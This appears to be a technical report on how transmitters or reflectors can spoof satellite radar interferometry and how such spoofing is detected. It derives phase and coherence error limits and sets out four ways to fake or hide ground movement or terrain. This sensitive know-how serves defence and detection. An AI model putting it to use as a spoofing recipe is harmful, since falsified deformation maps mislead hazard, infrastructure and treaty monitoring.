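# Spoofing of satellite radar interferometry and the hardening of learned systems that use it

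## How satellite radar measures the ground, and where false signals can enter

Interferometric synthetic aperture radar (InSAR) measures the height and movement of the ground from radar images, usually taken by satellites. The satellite sends microwave pulses towards the Earth and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Software then compares two images of the same place and converts small differences between them into terrain height or surface movement. In good conditions, the movement measurements are precise to millimetres. The University of Bergen's *InSAR for mapping ground deformation* (2025) lists landslides, glacier flow, subsidence and tectonic deformation among the processes researchers track with it.

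The European Space Agency (ESA) opened the way for regular use of satellite radar interferometry when it launched the radar satellite ERS-1 in July 1991. According to *InSAR Principles*, an ESA manual (Ferretti, Monti-Guarnieri and colleagues, 2007), the Landers earthquake of June 1992 in the Californian desert convinced geophysicists of the technique's value. Two images taken 105 days apart, one before the earthquake and one after, combined into a clear map of how the ground had shifted.

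The antenna picks up every signal in the radar's frequency band, whether or not the ground returned it. A transmitter or a metal reflector on the ground can therefore add to the recorded signal, and the stored data contain no label marking the addition as artificial. The steps between the antenna and the finished map determine whether the addition becomes a convincing false measurement.

### How the radar forms an image

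A radar finds the distance to an object from the time its echo takes to return. This separates near points from far ones, but a simple radar gives a very coarse picture in the direction of flight. In an example from NASA's *Get to Know SAR*, a 10-metre antenna operating at a wavelength of 10 cm sends out a beam one hundredth of a radian wide. From an altitude of 1,000 km, that beam covers 10 km of ground, so two buildings a kilometre apart along the flight path would appear as one.

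Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) gets round this by using the satellite's motion. The radar transmits continuously as it flies, so every point on the ground returns many echoes. The distance to each point changes predictably during the pass, which leaves a characteristic sequence in the echoes, called the point's phase history. Software corrects for each point's phase history and adds up the echoes. In NASA's example, the result matches what an antenna 10 km long would achieve, and the theoretical resolution improves from 10 km to 5 metres.

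This focusing also gives some protection, because a stray signal that does not follow the expected sequence spreads across the image instead of gathering into a point. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes SAR as inherently challenging to jam because it relies on long-term coherence and precise motion compensation, but also cites several studies that found ways to deceive SAR.

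Each pixel of the finished image holds an amplitude and a phase. Amplitude is the strength of the echo: exposed rock and cities look bright, while calm water looks dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite. Phase is the position within the wave cycle at which the echo arrives. The pulse covers the distance R to the ground twice, out and back, so at a wavelength λ the journey contributes a phase of

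φ = 4πR/λ

in radians, where 2π is one full cycle. Because the wave repeats, the phase fixes only the last fraction of a wavelength in a round trip of well over a thousand kilometres.

A pixel covers a patch of ground several metres across that contains many stones, branches or walls. Part C of the ESA manual, *InSAR processing*, treats the pixel as the sum of all their reflections, each with its own amplitude and phase. The patch is far larger than the wavelength, so phase varies almost at random from one pixel to the next, and a single image yields no useful phase information. A transmission from another source that lands in the same pixel is added to the sum like any other reflection.

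### From two images to a measured movement

The random part cancels when the satellite comes back and takes a second image of an unchanged surface. Gilman and Tsynkov (2022), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Radar Interferometry*, write the phase of a pixel as two terms, one from the way the ground reflects and one from the distance. If the ground reflects in the same way both times, subtraction removes the first term and leaves

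Δφ = (4π/λ) × ΔR

where ΔR is the change in distance between antenna and ground along the line of sight. A map of these phase differences is an interferogram. To make one, software aligns the two images to a fraction of a pixel and multiplies each pixel of the first by the complex conjugate of its counterpart in the second, an operation that subtracts the phases.

Much current monitoring uses Sentinel-1, a pair of European radar satellites. Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, in *Sentinel-1 Mission Status*, give their radar frequency as 5.405 GHz, a wavelength of about 5.55 cm. One full phase cycle (Δφ = 2π) therefore corresponds to a range change of ΔR = λ/2, or about 2.77 cm, and a one-millimetre change in range shifts the phase by about 13 degrees.

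Interferograms usually show phase as a repeating band of colours, and one complete band is a fringe. To estimate movement between two points, an analyst counts the fringes between them and multiplies by half the radar wavelength. ESA's *Sentinel-1 shows ground displacement after Venezuela earthquakes* (2026) presents an interferogram from 18 and 25 June 2026, before and after two large earthquakes near Caracas. The preliminary estimate is about 30 cm of movement along the line of sight, or roughly eleven fringes.

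The line of sight is slanted, so the measurement captures only part of most movements. Sentinel-1 views the ground at 20 to 45 degrees from the vertical. Ground that sinks straight down must therefore drop 2.95 to 3.92 cm to produce one fringe, depending on where it lies in the image.

Movement is also only one of the things that change the phase. Braun and Veci (2015), in *TOPS Interferometry Tutorial*, a guide to processing Sentinel-1 data, split the interferometric phase into five parts:

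Δφ = φ(Earth's curvature) + φ(terrain) + φ(displacement) + φ(atmosphere) + φ(noise)

Software calculates the first two from the satellite's orbit and an existing elevation model, and subtracts them. The atmospheric part, which comes from changes in humidity, temperature and pressure between the two dates, is harder to model and often isn't removed. None of the five terms represents an artificial signal, so any phase a transmitter adds ends up in the remainder, where an analyst will take it for movement, weather or noise.

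### Coherence, unwrapping and stable points

Analysts judge the quality of the phase by its coherence, a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently two images agree within a small area. If s₁ and s₂ are matching pixels of the two images, as complex numbers, then

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

where the sums run over a small window, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the software has already taken out phase trends due to terrain. Exposed rock and buildings can stay coherent for years. Dense vegetation and water change within milliseconds. In Braun and Veci's example, around the Polish city of Katowice, towns and farmland score above 0.6 and forest below 0.3.

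Ferretti and colleagues give an approximate formula for the phase error that follows from a given coherence:

σ ≈ √(1 − γ²) / (γ√(2N))

where N is the number of independent pixels in the average. With 30 such pixels, a coherence of 0.6 means an error of about 10 degrees, or 0.8 mm of movement for Sentinel-1. At a coherence of 0.3 the error is about 24 degrees, or 1.8 mm. These figures cover random noise only. A steady artificial signal can agree with itself from one image to the next, so high coherence does not prove that the ground produced the phase.

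An interferogram leaves out whole cycles. For Sentinel-1, a point that has moved 1 cm and a point that has moved 3.77 cm have the same phase. Phase unwrapping software recovers the missing cycles by following the differences between neighbouring pixels and adding or subtracting a cycle where the phase jumps. Ferretti and colleagues point out that the problem usually has no unique solution, so the software needs outside assumptions to choose one. Braun and Veci suggest a minimum coherence of 0.3 and warn of errors in cities with many vertical structures. A mistake in one place can shift everything beyond it by a multiple of 2.77 cm. Even a correct result gives only the movement of one point relative to another, not an absolute position.

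Longer records reduce some of these errors. *Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar Statistical Inference in Deformation Measurement and Geophysical Inversion* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes persistent scatterers from distributed scatterers. A persistent scatterer is a point whose echo stays stable over many passes. A distributed scatterer, such as a field, returns many weak reflections that vary more over time. Software can use the phase of a persistent scatterer directly, but for distributed scatterers it has to average neighbouring pixels first.

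Buildings and bridges often make good persistent scatterers because their right angles send the pulse straight back. Corner reflectors are passive metal targets designed to do the same, and engineers use them to calibrate NISAR, the radar satellite that NASA built with the Indian space agency. NASA notes that a strong response from a corner reflector, or from the receiving antenna of a ground station in Alaska, can appear as a bright cross in the image. Because artificial targets are an ordinary part of radar data, their presence alone is not a sign of deception.

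### Height from one pass, movement from several

The phase difference also depends on the separation between the two antenna positions, called the baseline. Two slightly different views reveal relief, somewhat as a person's two eyes do. The part of the baseline at right angles to the line of sight, the perpendicular baseline, determines how strongly height affects the phase. For ERS-1, Ferretti and colleagues calculate that a perpendicular baseline of 100 metres gives one full phase cycle for every 93 metres of height. A longer baseline makes the phase more sensitive to height, but it makes the two views less alike, which adds noise. The best compromise for ERS-1 is about 300 to 400 metres, and at about 1,150 metres on flat ground the phase becomes pure noise.

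In single-pass interferometry, two antennas record the scene at the same time. The ground has no time to move between images and the air hardly differs, so the phase mostly reflects height. The Shuttle Radar Topography Mission mapped most of the world's land this way in February 2000. The satellite pair TanDEM-X later supplied the data for the Copernicus elevation model, according to NASA's *An Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) and Its Applications* (2024). If only one antenna transmits and both receive, both images share the outward path, so the factor in the formula falls from 4π/λ to 2π/λ.

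Repeat-pass interferometry, the method for measuring ground movement, uses images from successive passes over the same area, six days apart for the Sentinel-1 pair and twelve for NISAR. According to NASA's *Interferometry*, NISAR can detect large-scale deformation at rates as small as 4 mm a year.

The same phase error produces a much larger error in height than in movement. For ERS-1 with a baseline of 150 metres, Ferretti and colleagues find that a metre of movement changes the phase by 225 radians, while a metre of height changes it by only about a tenth of a radian. A phase error of one radian therefore appears as about 10 metres of false height or 4.4 millimetres of false movement.

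Most published work on InSAR spoofing simulates single-pass measurement of height, but most monitoring uses repeat-pass measurement of movement. The single-pass results apply only partly to repeat-pass systems, because a false signal there has to stay consistent across days, and often across dozens of images, while in a single-pass system it has to be plausible at two antennas at one moment.

### What the measurements are for

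Volcano monitoring is one of the oldest uses. An ERS interferogram from 11 July and 15 August 2001 mapped how Mount Etna deformed during an eruption. More recently, Penn State's *Double trouble* reports six years of satellite measurements at Masaya, a volcano in Nicaragua with two million people living within 13 miles. The ground first sank and then rose, which the researchers interpreted as the refilling of a magma reservoir. Such an interpretation depends on the direction and timing of a small movement.

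Infrastructure monitoring aims to find ground that is sinking under buildings, roads or pipes. *A Deep Learning Approach for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting of InSAR Ground Deformation* (Yao, Azadnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses Sentinel-1 records from eastern Ireland to forecast such movement. Old mines raise the same concern around Katowice. Braun and Veci's worked example shows hollows there, up to 100 metres across, that sank by as much as 8 cm between two images in December 2019, though they note that field measurements have to confirm the figure.

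After a disaster, interferograms show where the ground moved, as in Venezuela, and coherence can help locate damage. A collapsed building no longer returns the same combination of echoes, so coherence drops at that spot. NASA lists infrastructure damaged by natural disasters among the changes NISAR is meant to track.

Public examples from military and treaty monitoring mostly concern radar images or satellite imagery in general, rather than interferometry. *Extending the Battlespace to Space*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukraine's use of data from ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar satellites image the Earth at night and through cloud. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to automated analysis of satellite data, cites a 2016 study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on using satellites to verify non-proliferation and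 disarmament. Interferometry is attractive for such monitoring because underground excavation can lower the surface above it, as the mines of Katowice show. Military and treaty monitoring are also the uses in which someone has the clearest motive to falsify the result.

### From the antenna to a decision

A false ground signal enters at the satellite's receiving antenna, the start of the chain. If it survives processing, it takes a different form at each later stage.

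| Stage | What the stage holds | What a false ground signal has become |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna | Echoes and any other signal in the band | An extra wave that arrives with the echoes |
| Raw data | Digital samples of the received signal | Part of the samples |
| Image | An amplitude and a phase for each pixel | Altered pixels, or a smear |
| Interferogram | Phase differences, with a coherence score | A false phase pattern or a loss of coherence |
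| Time series | Movement of each point over many dates | Apparent movement, or a gap in the record |
| Learned system | A cleaned map, a classification or a forecast | An altered input |
| Decision | A warning, an inspection, an assessment | A false alarm or a missed event |

A learned system, meaning software whose behaviour engineers fit to data, can sit at more than one point in this chain. *InSARFlow* (2026) presents a neural network that removes noise from a single interferogram before unwrapping. Yao and colleagues built a system for the end of the chain, which turns scattered point measurements into a regular grid of movement over space and time and predicts how the ground will move next. Networks that classify interferograms, for instance to flag volcanic unrest, sit between the two.

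The later a system comes in the processing chain, the less evidence it has for detecting a false signal. A forecasting model receives displacements in millimetres, without the raw echoes that might have revealed a transmitter. MITRE's *Sensor Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, notes more generally that quality flags and derived products "inherit the deception" in a falsified measurement. *Near-Real-Time InSAR Phase Estimation for Large-Scale Surface Displacement Monitoring* (2025) cites a national monitoring service in Norway, as well as the European Ground Motion Service and LiCSAR, an automatic tool for tectonic and volcanic activity. With coverage that wide, people cannot inspect every interferogram by eye.

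Attackers could also interfere after the satellite has recorded its data. *QUASAR* (2026) considers an adversary who impersonates a radar satellite and injects fabricated raw data to generate false imagery, and it proposes recognising the real satellite by physical traits of its pulses. An intruder might also alter archived files. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) documents major breaches of ESA's computer systems. A downlink jammer can stop data from arriving by drowning out the satellite's transmissions to its ground station.

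Such tampering with files and links is outside the scope of this report and calls for different defences. Encryption, digital signatures and access controls can show that a file came from the right satellite and has not been changed since. They do not protect against a transmitter on the ground, because the satellite itself records the false signal and the resulting file is authentic.

### Jamming, spoofing and accidental interference

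Radio-frequency interference (RFI) is any unwanted transmission that the satellite receives in its band. The main kinds differ in whether somebody intended to affect the radar and in what happens to the measurement.

Interference can also be accidental. *Precise Representation Model of SAR Saturated Interference* (2025) names ground-based radars, communication equipment and other SAR satellites as sources. Some writers, including the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre for the American space programme, call this "accidental jamming", but "jamming" is clearer if it is kept for deliberate acts.

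Jamming is deliberate interference that hides or degrades the measurement. The simplest form raises the noise at the receiver until the echoes disappear. Spoofing uses deliberate signals to produce a false but believable measurement. Radar engineers call it deception jamming or deceptive jamming. Calatrava and colleagues say the usual method is to intercept the radar's signal, modify it and replay it, and they compare it to counterfeit navigation signals that make a receiver report the wrong position or time. The device that sends the pulse back is a transponder, which is also used legitimately for calibration. MITRE's *Spoofing* defines the term more broadly, as an adversary forging any input that a system treats as trustworthy, including sensor measurements.

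Spoofing does not require a transmitter. Calatrava and colleagues divide jamming into active methods, which emit energy, and passive ones, which only reflect it. Survey teams install corner reflectors for calibration, but somebody could use the same reflector for spoofing by moving it a few millimetres between passes to imitate subsidence.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. A clumsy attempt at spoofing may only destroy coherence, as jamming does, and an innocent transmitter might by chance leave a pattern that looks like real movement. The satellite's data are seldom enough to identify the cause. Miranda and colleagues use the label "jamming" for persistent interference over specific areas, but a civilian radar at a fixed site would also cause persistent interference. According to the Aerospace Corporation, mapping radio sources from space can help distinguish deliberate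 from unintentional interference, but does not by itself establish intent. Three centimetres of false subsidence mislead the map's users equally whether the interference is deliberate or accidental. Intent matters more for defence, because a deliberate attacker can change the signal once a filter starts to catch it.

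## What an added signal does to phase and coherence

How far an artificial signal can shift the measurement depends on its strength relative to the true echo and on whether it repeats from one image to the next.

### The largest phase error

A pixel's complex number can be drawn as an arrow whose length is the amplitude and whose direction is the phase. Interference adds a second arrow at the tip of the first, and the satellite records only their sum, the arrow from the start of the first to the tip of the second. *Small Reflectors for Ground Motion Monitoring With InSAR* (Dheenathayalan, Caro Cuenca and colleagues, 2017) uses this diagram for a reflector whose echo mixes with reflections from its surroundings, and the same geometry applies to a transmitter's signal.

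Let the true echo have length 1 and the added signal length a, at an angle θ to the echo. The phase error ε is then given by

tan ε = a sin θ / (1 + a cos θ)

If the two arrows lie along the same line, only the amplitude changes. As θ runs through a full cycle, the final tip traces a circle of radius a around the tip of the true echo. When a is less than 1, the error is largest where a line from the starting point just touches this circle. That line meets the circle's radius at a right angle, which gives a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse 1 and opposite side a, so

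ε(max) = arcsin(a)

A difference of 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of 10 in power and about 3.16 in amplitude. Interference 10 dB below the echo therefore has a = 0.316 and can shift the phase by at most 18.4 degrees, or 1.4 mm of range at Sentinel-1's wavelength. For interference 20 dB below the echo, a = 0.1 and the limits are 5.7 degrees and 0.44 mm. These figures assume that only one of the two images contains the interference.

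Typical errors are smaller. If θ is random, the root-mean-square error at 10 dB below the echo is about 13 degrees, or 1.0 mm. For two images that both contain random background, Dheenathayalan and colleagues approximate the standard deviation of the interferogram phase, in radians, as 1/√SCR, where SCR is the ratio of the reflector's power to that of its surroundings. A ratio of 10 (10 dB) gives 18 degrees. Their simulations support the approximation above 10 dB, but at lower ratios it underestimates the error, by up to 0.28 radians when the two powers are equal.

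### Interference in both images, and interference that dominates

When both images contain interference, the error in the interferogram is the difference between their errors, ε₁ − ε₂. If these have opposite signs, the maximum error is twice that for one image, reaching 36.9 degrees or 2.8 mm for interference 10 dB below the echo. If the interference has the same phase relative to the true echo in both images, the errors cancel and the interferogram is correct. This happens with a fixed reflector on unmoving ground, seen from the same position each time.

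When a exceeds 1, the circle encloses the starting point and the phase error can take any value. The recorded phase then follows the phase of the added signal, and the true echo can shift it by at most arcsin(1/a).

If the added signal dominates only one image, the interferogram turns to noise, because the ground's random phase in the clean image no longer has a matching phase in the other image to cancel it. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Mutual Interference between Spaceborne SARs*, show single Sentinel-1 images in which interference masks the ground's echoes, and warn that such damage harms later processing, including interferometry. To create a convincing false measurement, the added signal has to dominate both images and stay consistent between them.

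### How much coherence is lost

Let S be the power of the echo and I the power of the interference, each the same in both images. Suppose the interference in one image is unrelated to the ground and to the interference in the other. In the numerator of the coherence formula, every product that involves interference then averages to zero. In the denominator the interference still counts, because the total power in each image rises from S to S + I. A coherence that would have been γ₀ becomes

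γ = γ₀ × S/(S + I) = γ₀ / (1 + I/S)

If only one image contains interference, only its power grows, and the factor is 1/√(1 + I/S). *Radar Interferometry Part7* (2010), a tutorial from the remote sensing engineering society IEEE GRSS, gives the same derivation for receiver noise.

| Interference power | Largest error, one image | Largest error, both images | Coherence factor, one image | Coherence factor, both images |
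|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB below the echo | 5.7°, 0.44 mm | 11.5°, 0.89 mm | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 10 dB below | 18.4°, 1.4 mm | 36.9°, 2.8 mm | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Equal to the echo | 90°, 6.9 mm | 180°, 13.9 mm | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 dB above | No limit | No limit | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The distances are for Sentinel-1, and the coherence factors assume unrelated interference. On farmland with a coherence of 0.6, interference as strong as the echo in both images lowers the coherence to 0.3 and more than doubles the expected phase error.

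The loss of coherence varies across a scene because the echo power S varies. If interference reaches both images at 10 dB below the echo from a bright roof, and a nearby road reflects 15 dB less than the roof, the roof keeps 91% of its coherence and the road only 24%. The pattern of loss can therefore follow the brightness of the ground rather than the position of the transmitter.

### Measurements from LuTan-1

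LuTan-1 is a Chinese mission with two radar satellites, in orbit since 2022. It operates at 1.26 GHz, a wavelength of about 23.8 cm, in a band that many other radio services use. At this wavelength, a phase error of 18.4 degrees corresponds to 6.1 mm of range, compared with 1.4 mm for Sentinel-1.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Radio Frequency Interference Signatures in L-Band LuTan-1 InSAR* (2024) is the first assessment of interference in the mission's interferometry, and covers both single-pass and repeat-pass data. Liu, Tao and colleagues, in *On the RFI Detection in Differential Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar*, take their model from it. In the notation used here, with magnitude bars added, the coherence of two matching pixels is

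γ = |γ(S) √(S₁S₂) e^(jφ(S)) + γ(I) √(I₁I₂) e^(jφ(I))| / √((S₁ + I₁ + N₁)(S₂ + I₂ + N₂))

S, I and N are the powers of the echo, the interference and the receiver noise in images 1 and 2. γ(S) and γ(I) measure how well the echoes and the interference agree between the images, and φ(S) and φ(I) are their phase differences. If the interference is unrelated between the two images, γ(I) is zero. If the powers are also equal in both images and the noise is negligible, the equation reduces to the factor 1/(1 + I/S) derived above.

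Liu and colleagues tested a repeat-pass pair in which only one image contained interference. Coherence was close to 1 over most clean areas and low where the interference lay. Filtering out the interference raised mean coherence from 0.9246 to 0.9662. The one-image formula gives the same proportional loss for interference spread evenly over the scene at about 10 dB below the echo. The real interference was uneven, so some places lost much more coherence than the mean suggests. The result agrees with the model that interference lowers coherence, but it does not test the size of the predicted loss because Liu and colleagues do not report the interference power. They measured only coherence and did not compare the resulting ground movement with an independent record.

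Their detection method subtracts one image from the other after correcting for the phase difference. This removes much of the ground echo and makes weak interference easier to find. The remaining echo has a power of 2S(1 − γ), where S is the echo's power in each image and γ is the coherence. The method therefore helps whenever coherence exceeds 0.5, and at a coherence of 0.95 only a tenth of the echo's power is left. This assumes that one image contains no false signal. A false signal in both images would also partly cancel if its phase difference were close to that of the ground echo.

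LuTan-1 also has a weakness that the arrow model does not cover. Its two satellites exchange a radio signal to keep their phases synchronised. According to *Demonstration of Phase-Preserving Synchronization RFI Suppression for L-Band Spaceborne Bistatic Interferometric SAR* (2024), interference from communication satellites and ground radars often contaminates this signal and makes the elevation model inaccurate.

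### When the interference matches

The second term in the LuTan-1 equation matters most for spoofing. If the interference agrees with itself between the images, it biases the phase as well as adding noise. Averaging over neighbouring pixels does not remove this bias. It does remove the products of echo and interference, so the limit depends on the ratio of powers rather than amplitudes. With equal powers in both images, the largest bias is

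arcsin(γ(I) I / γ(S) S)

as long as the fraction is below 1. For perfectly steady interference 10 dB below a perfectly coherent echo, the limit is 5.7 degrees, or 0.44 mm for Sentinel-1. If the ground's own coherence is only 0.4, the limit rises to 14.5 degrees, or 1.1 mm. Steady interference has more influence where the ground is a poor target.

An added signal can also raise the coherence. If a forest has a coherence of 0.3 and the added signal is perfectly steady, with equal power and the same phase difference, the combined coherence is (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and a pixel that an analyst might have discarded now looks usable. The combined coherence is lower if the phase differences disagree. For equal powers and perfect coherence on both sides, it is 0.71 when the phase differences are a quarter of a cycle apart and zero when they are half a cycle apart. A spoofer who wants a large false shift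 therefore needs a signal much stronger than the true echo, or the attempt destroys the coherence that would make the shift believable.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of the Effect of Interference on InSAR*, found both effects in simulations of single-pass interferometry. Weak interference barely changed the coherence from its original value of 0.98 in their example. Strong interference that did not line up between the two images lowered the coherence and made the phase noisy. Strong interference that did line up raised the coherence almost to 1, while the phase approached a constant. At intermediate strength, the coherence map had light and dark bands because the true phase varied across the terrain, moving in and out of step with the false phase.

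The phase becomes constant because the transmitter is in one place, so the difference between its distances to the two antennas is the same in every pixel that its signal fills. Once software subtracts the regular pattern it expects from the Earth's curvature, the constant phase becomes a slope, so it does not represent flat ground. Xu and colleagues show in simulation that false phase can have very high coherence, but their example does not produce an invented landscape.

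### How errors spread through processing

The limits in the table apply to a single pixel. Processing then combines pixels and dates, which can turn a small local error into a larger one elsewhere.

Software must first align the images, and Liu and colleagues warn that interference can spoil this step. Sentinel-1 is especially sensitive to misalignment because it sweeps its antenna along the flight direction while it records each block of the image, called a burst. The German space agency's *Interferometric TOPS Chain Description* (2014) requires alignment to about 1 cm, or a thousandth of a pixel, to keep phase jumps between bursts within ±1.5 degrees. ESA's *TOPSAR Processing* says the same fraction of a pixel is needed to keep the phase error below 3 degrees, or 0.23 mm. The error grows in proportion to the misalignment, so a misalignment of a hundredth of a pixel could cause an error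 of up to 30 degrees, or 2.3 mm.

Software can reach this accuracy by estimating the remaining shift from phase jumps between bursts. Wang, Xu and Fialko (2017), in *Improving Burst Alignment in TOPS Interferometry With Bivariate Enhanced Spectral Diversity*, report that this refinement sometimes fails. In principle, interference in the areas the refinement relies on could misalign parts of the image that the interference did not reach.

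Good alignment does not prove that the images are free of jamming either. *Analysis on the effects of deceived jamming on the co-registration of INSAR* simulated two kinds of deceptive jamming. One lowered the correlation between the images, while the other, rebound jamming, left coherence high but produced elevations very different from the real ones.

Phase unwrapping can spread errors much further. *Merging Point Data for InSAR Deformation Processing* (2024) compares it to recovering a surface from imperfect measurements of its slope. The result at one point depends on all the data in the area, so it can change when the surrounding data change. The textbook chapter *Phase unwrapping* uses the July 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California to illustrate the difficulty. An analyst can count fringes along a path from one side of the rupture to the other, but low coherence near the main ruptures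 makes it hard to find a unique answer.

A band of interference could divide an otherwise coherent area in the same way and put the phase of the whole far side off by one cycle. For Sentinel-1, this error is about twenty times the largest that interference can cause directly when it is 10 dB below the echo in one image.

How the software pairs the images determines whether such an error also spreads through time. Mirzaee, Amelung and Fattahi (2023) find that unwrapping errors do not propagate if every interferogram shares one reference image. If the software links each image only to the next, a wrong cycle in one interferogram remains in the total for every later date.

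Software measures movement relative to a reference point that it treats as fixed. If an added signal makes that point appear to rise by 3 mm along the line of sight, every other point appears to sink by 3 mm, including those with perfect data. Wang and colleagues describe a similar convention for dates, which sets the phase of one chosen image to zero. A false phase at one pixel in that image shifts the pixel's whole record by the same amount but leaves the movement between later dates unchanged. A false phase in any other image produces a spike on that image's date. Neither error resembles steady subsidence, which an added signal can imitate only by changing from pass to pass.

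### Four possible manipulations

These effects suggest four ways to manipulate a measurement. They differ in how consistent the added signal must be over time and between the satellite's northbound and southbound passes, which view the ground from different sides.

| Manipulation | Across passes | Across viewing directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lost coherence | Unrelated signals are enough, but they must recur to leave a long gap | Interference must reach the satellite in each direction |
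| False stable point | A strong echo with a steady phase on nearly every pass | A suitable echo in each direction |
| False movement at a point | A strong echo whose phase changes in a believable sequence | Two sequences that fit one believable movement |
| False wide-area pattern | A smooth, coherent phase over many pixels, without a step at the edges | Two patterns that fit the same surface or movement |

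Lost coherence is the best-documented effect, because accidental interference has caused it in data from working satellites. In the LuTan-1 test, one affected image was enough to cause it. Recchia, Franceschi and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of interferometric coherence through RFI mitigation in Sentinel-1 products*, show a pair of images over Dubai with interference in the same place on both passes, probably from one emitter. In a series of 30 images with a single reference image, interference in the reference image damages all 29 interferograms, while interference in any other image damages only one. An analyst can see the resulting gap but may miss real movement within it.

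Creating a false stable point is close to ordinary surveying practice. Dheenathayalan and colleagues installed units about the size of a paving tile, each holding two reflectors, one for each viewing direction. The reflectors' echoes were only 5 to 6 dB above their surroundings, but after filtering, the team measured movement to within a few millimetres. Radar operators commonly require 13 dB to detect a target, so such a reflector can supply a useful phase and still be hard to see in a single image.

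These experiments show that an artificial point can give a reliable measurement, but not that it can hide subsidence. A reflector fixed to sinking ground sinks with it. To hide the sinking, the reflector would have to stand on something stable, or someone would have to raise it between passes. If its echo kept a steady phase and was 10 dB stronger than the ground's, the apparent movement under the arrow model would be at most 2.8 mm, however far the ground sank. Neighbouring points would still show the sinking.

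Faking movement at a point requires the same strong echo, with a phase that changes over time. Field experiments test this directly by moving reflectors. For Sentinel-1, a false trend of 1 cm a year along the line of sight adds only about 2 degrees of phase every six days, so irregularities of a few degrees could pass for noise. If the phase jumps by more than half a cycle (1.39 cm) between images, the unwrapping software may choose the wrong cycle.

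A second viewing direction is only a limited check on such a point, because two measurements can always fit two unknown components of movement. Suppose a false signal makes the ground appear to move 10 mm away from the satellite in one view, while the other view shows no movement, and both views are 35 degrees from the vertical. An analyst who assumes no north–south movement would calculate 6.1 mm of sinking and 8.7 mm of east–west movement. The analyst would then have to judge whether the east–west movement makes sense for that site, or find a third measurement. This follows from the geometry alone, and the experiments described here did not test it with a false signal.

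A false wide-area pattern is the most demanding to produce because the signal has to replace the true echoes over many pixels and vary smoothly enough to unwrap correctly. The evidence for it comes from single-pass simulations, including those that create false terrain. Xu and colleagues left the effect of interference on images from separate passes to future research. The table's requirements for repeat-pass monitoring are derived from how the measurement works. The false pattern has to stay coherent over days or months and agree with the real ground at its edges. A pattern that meets these requirements could still be lost from the final map, because software often removes smooth trends in space and time as atmospheric effects.

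## Simulations of false terrain and of its detection

A false elevation model could hide an embankment or show a hill that does not exist. Researchers, mostly at Chinese universities and institutes, have studied how to create and detect such false terrain in single-pass interferometry since at least 2006, responding to one another's work. A single fixed transponder leaves a recognisable trace in the interferogram. Coordinated transponders can remove the trace, but additional antennas make the coordination harder. Nearly all of the evidence comes from computer simulation.

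### Why a single transponder cannot choose the height

When one antenna transmits and both receive, the phase difference for a point P on the ground is

Δφ(real) = (2π/λ) × (R₁(P) − R₂(P))

Here R₁(P) and R₂(P) are the distances from P to the two antennas. Their difference depends on the direction of P, and the direction and range give the height of P.

A transponder at a fixed position J receives the same pulse, delays it and sends it back. The delay determines where the false point appears in the image. Both antennas receive this one transmission, so the delay and any phase that the device adds are the same in both images, and subtraction removes them. What remains is

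Δφ(false) = (2π/λ) × (R₁(J) − R₂(J))

This formula contains the position of the transponder but not the position or height of the false point, so the phase difference would be the same whether an attacker set the device to imitate a tower or a valley. In effect, every false point lies in the direction of the transponder.

*Deceptive Jamming Detection for SAR Based on Cross-Track Interferometry* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2018) simulates a false scene received by two antennas 200 metres apart at an altitude of about 515 km, with parameters based on the TanDEM-X satellites. In that geometry, level ground produces a full cycle of phase about every 30 pixels of range, because each pixel lies in a slightly different direction from the last. The phase of a false scene stays close to one value. After the usual correction for level ground, the false scene appears as a slope of about 71 degrees falling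 away from the satellite, or a drop of 0.94 metres for every metre of added range. Real ground could produce the same phase only if it lay almost exactly along the line of sight, as a cliff edge-on to the radar might.

The false phase is nearly constant. It changes slowly along the flight direction because the distances to the transponder change a little as the radar flies past, but it barely varies along a line of pixels at increasing range.

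### Using the constant phase as a test

Tang and Wang (2006), in *The Study of the Characteristic of InSAR in ECCM*, proposed using this difference to recognise deception. They added simulated signals from a fixed ground transmitter to real interferometric data from an X-band radar (wavelength about 3 cm). Noise jamming 10 dB above the echo removed almost all the phase variation with range. False bright spots about as strong as the echo only distorted the phase in the area they covered. As the arrow model predicts, the constant phase is clearest when the false signal is strong. An attacker who weakens the signal makes this trace fainter, but also makes the false scene fainter.

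Feng and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic procedure:

1. Software aligns the two images, coarsely by their amplitudes and then finely with the phase included.
2. It forms the interferogram.
3. It filters out noise. To avoid blurring real fringes, it first estimates and removes the local slope of the phase, then averages what is left and puts the slope back.
4. Within a small moving window, it estimates how fast the phase changes with range. Where the rate is close to zero, it marks the pixel as false.

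The simulated image of mountainous terrain had 1,093,016 pixels, and a single fixed transmitter had altered 58,978 of them. The procedure marked 61,283 pixels as false, of which 57,116 were false and 4,167 were real ground. It found 96.84% of the false pixels. Feng and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, which is the wrongly marked pixels divided by all pixels in the image.

The same counts are less favourable for an operator, because most images would contain no false target. About 6.8% of the marked pixels were real ground, in an image where the false target covered more than 5% of the scene. If the procedure marked the same share of real ground in a clean image of this size, it would mark about 4,400 pixels. The number could be lower if many of the errors lay along the edge of the false target. A practical alarm would probably have to require a minimum connected area of marked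 pixels. The figures come from one scene, one signal strength and one threshold.

### Removing the false signal

A known phase difference also lets the radar cancel the false signal. Tang and Wang shift the phase of one image so that the false signal matches its copy in the other, then subtract. If they can't measure the required shift directly, they try shifts across a full cycle and keep the one that cancels the signal best.

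The subtraction also changes the ground echo. If δ is the difference between the false phase and the ground's own phase at a pixel, the echo's amplitude is multiplied by

|1 − e^(iδ)| = 2 |sin(δ/2)|

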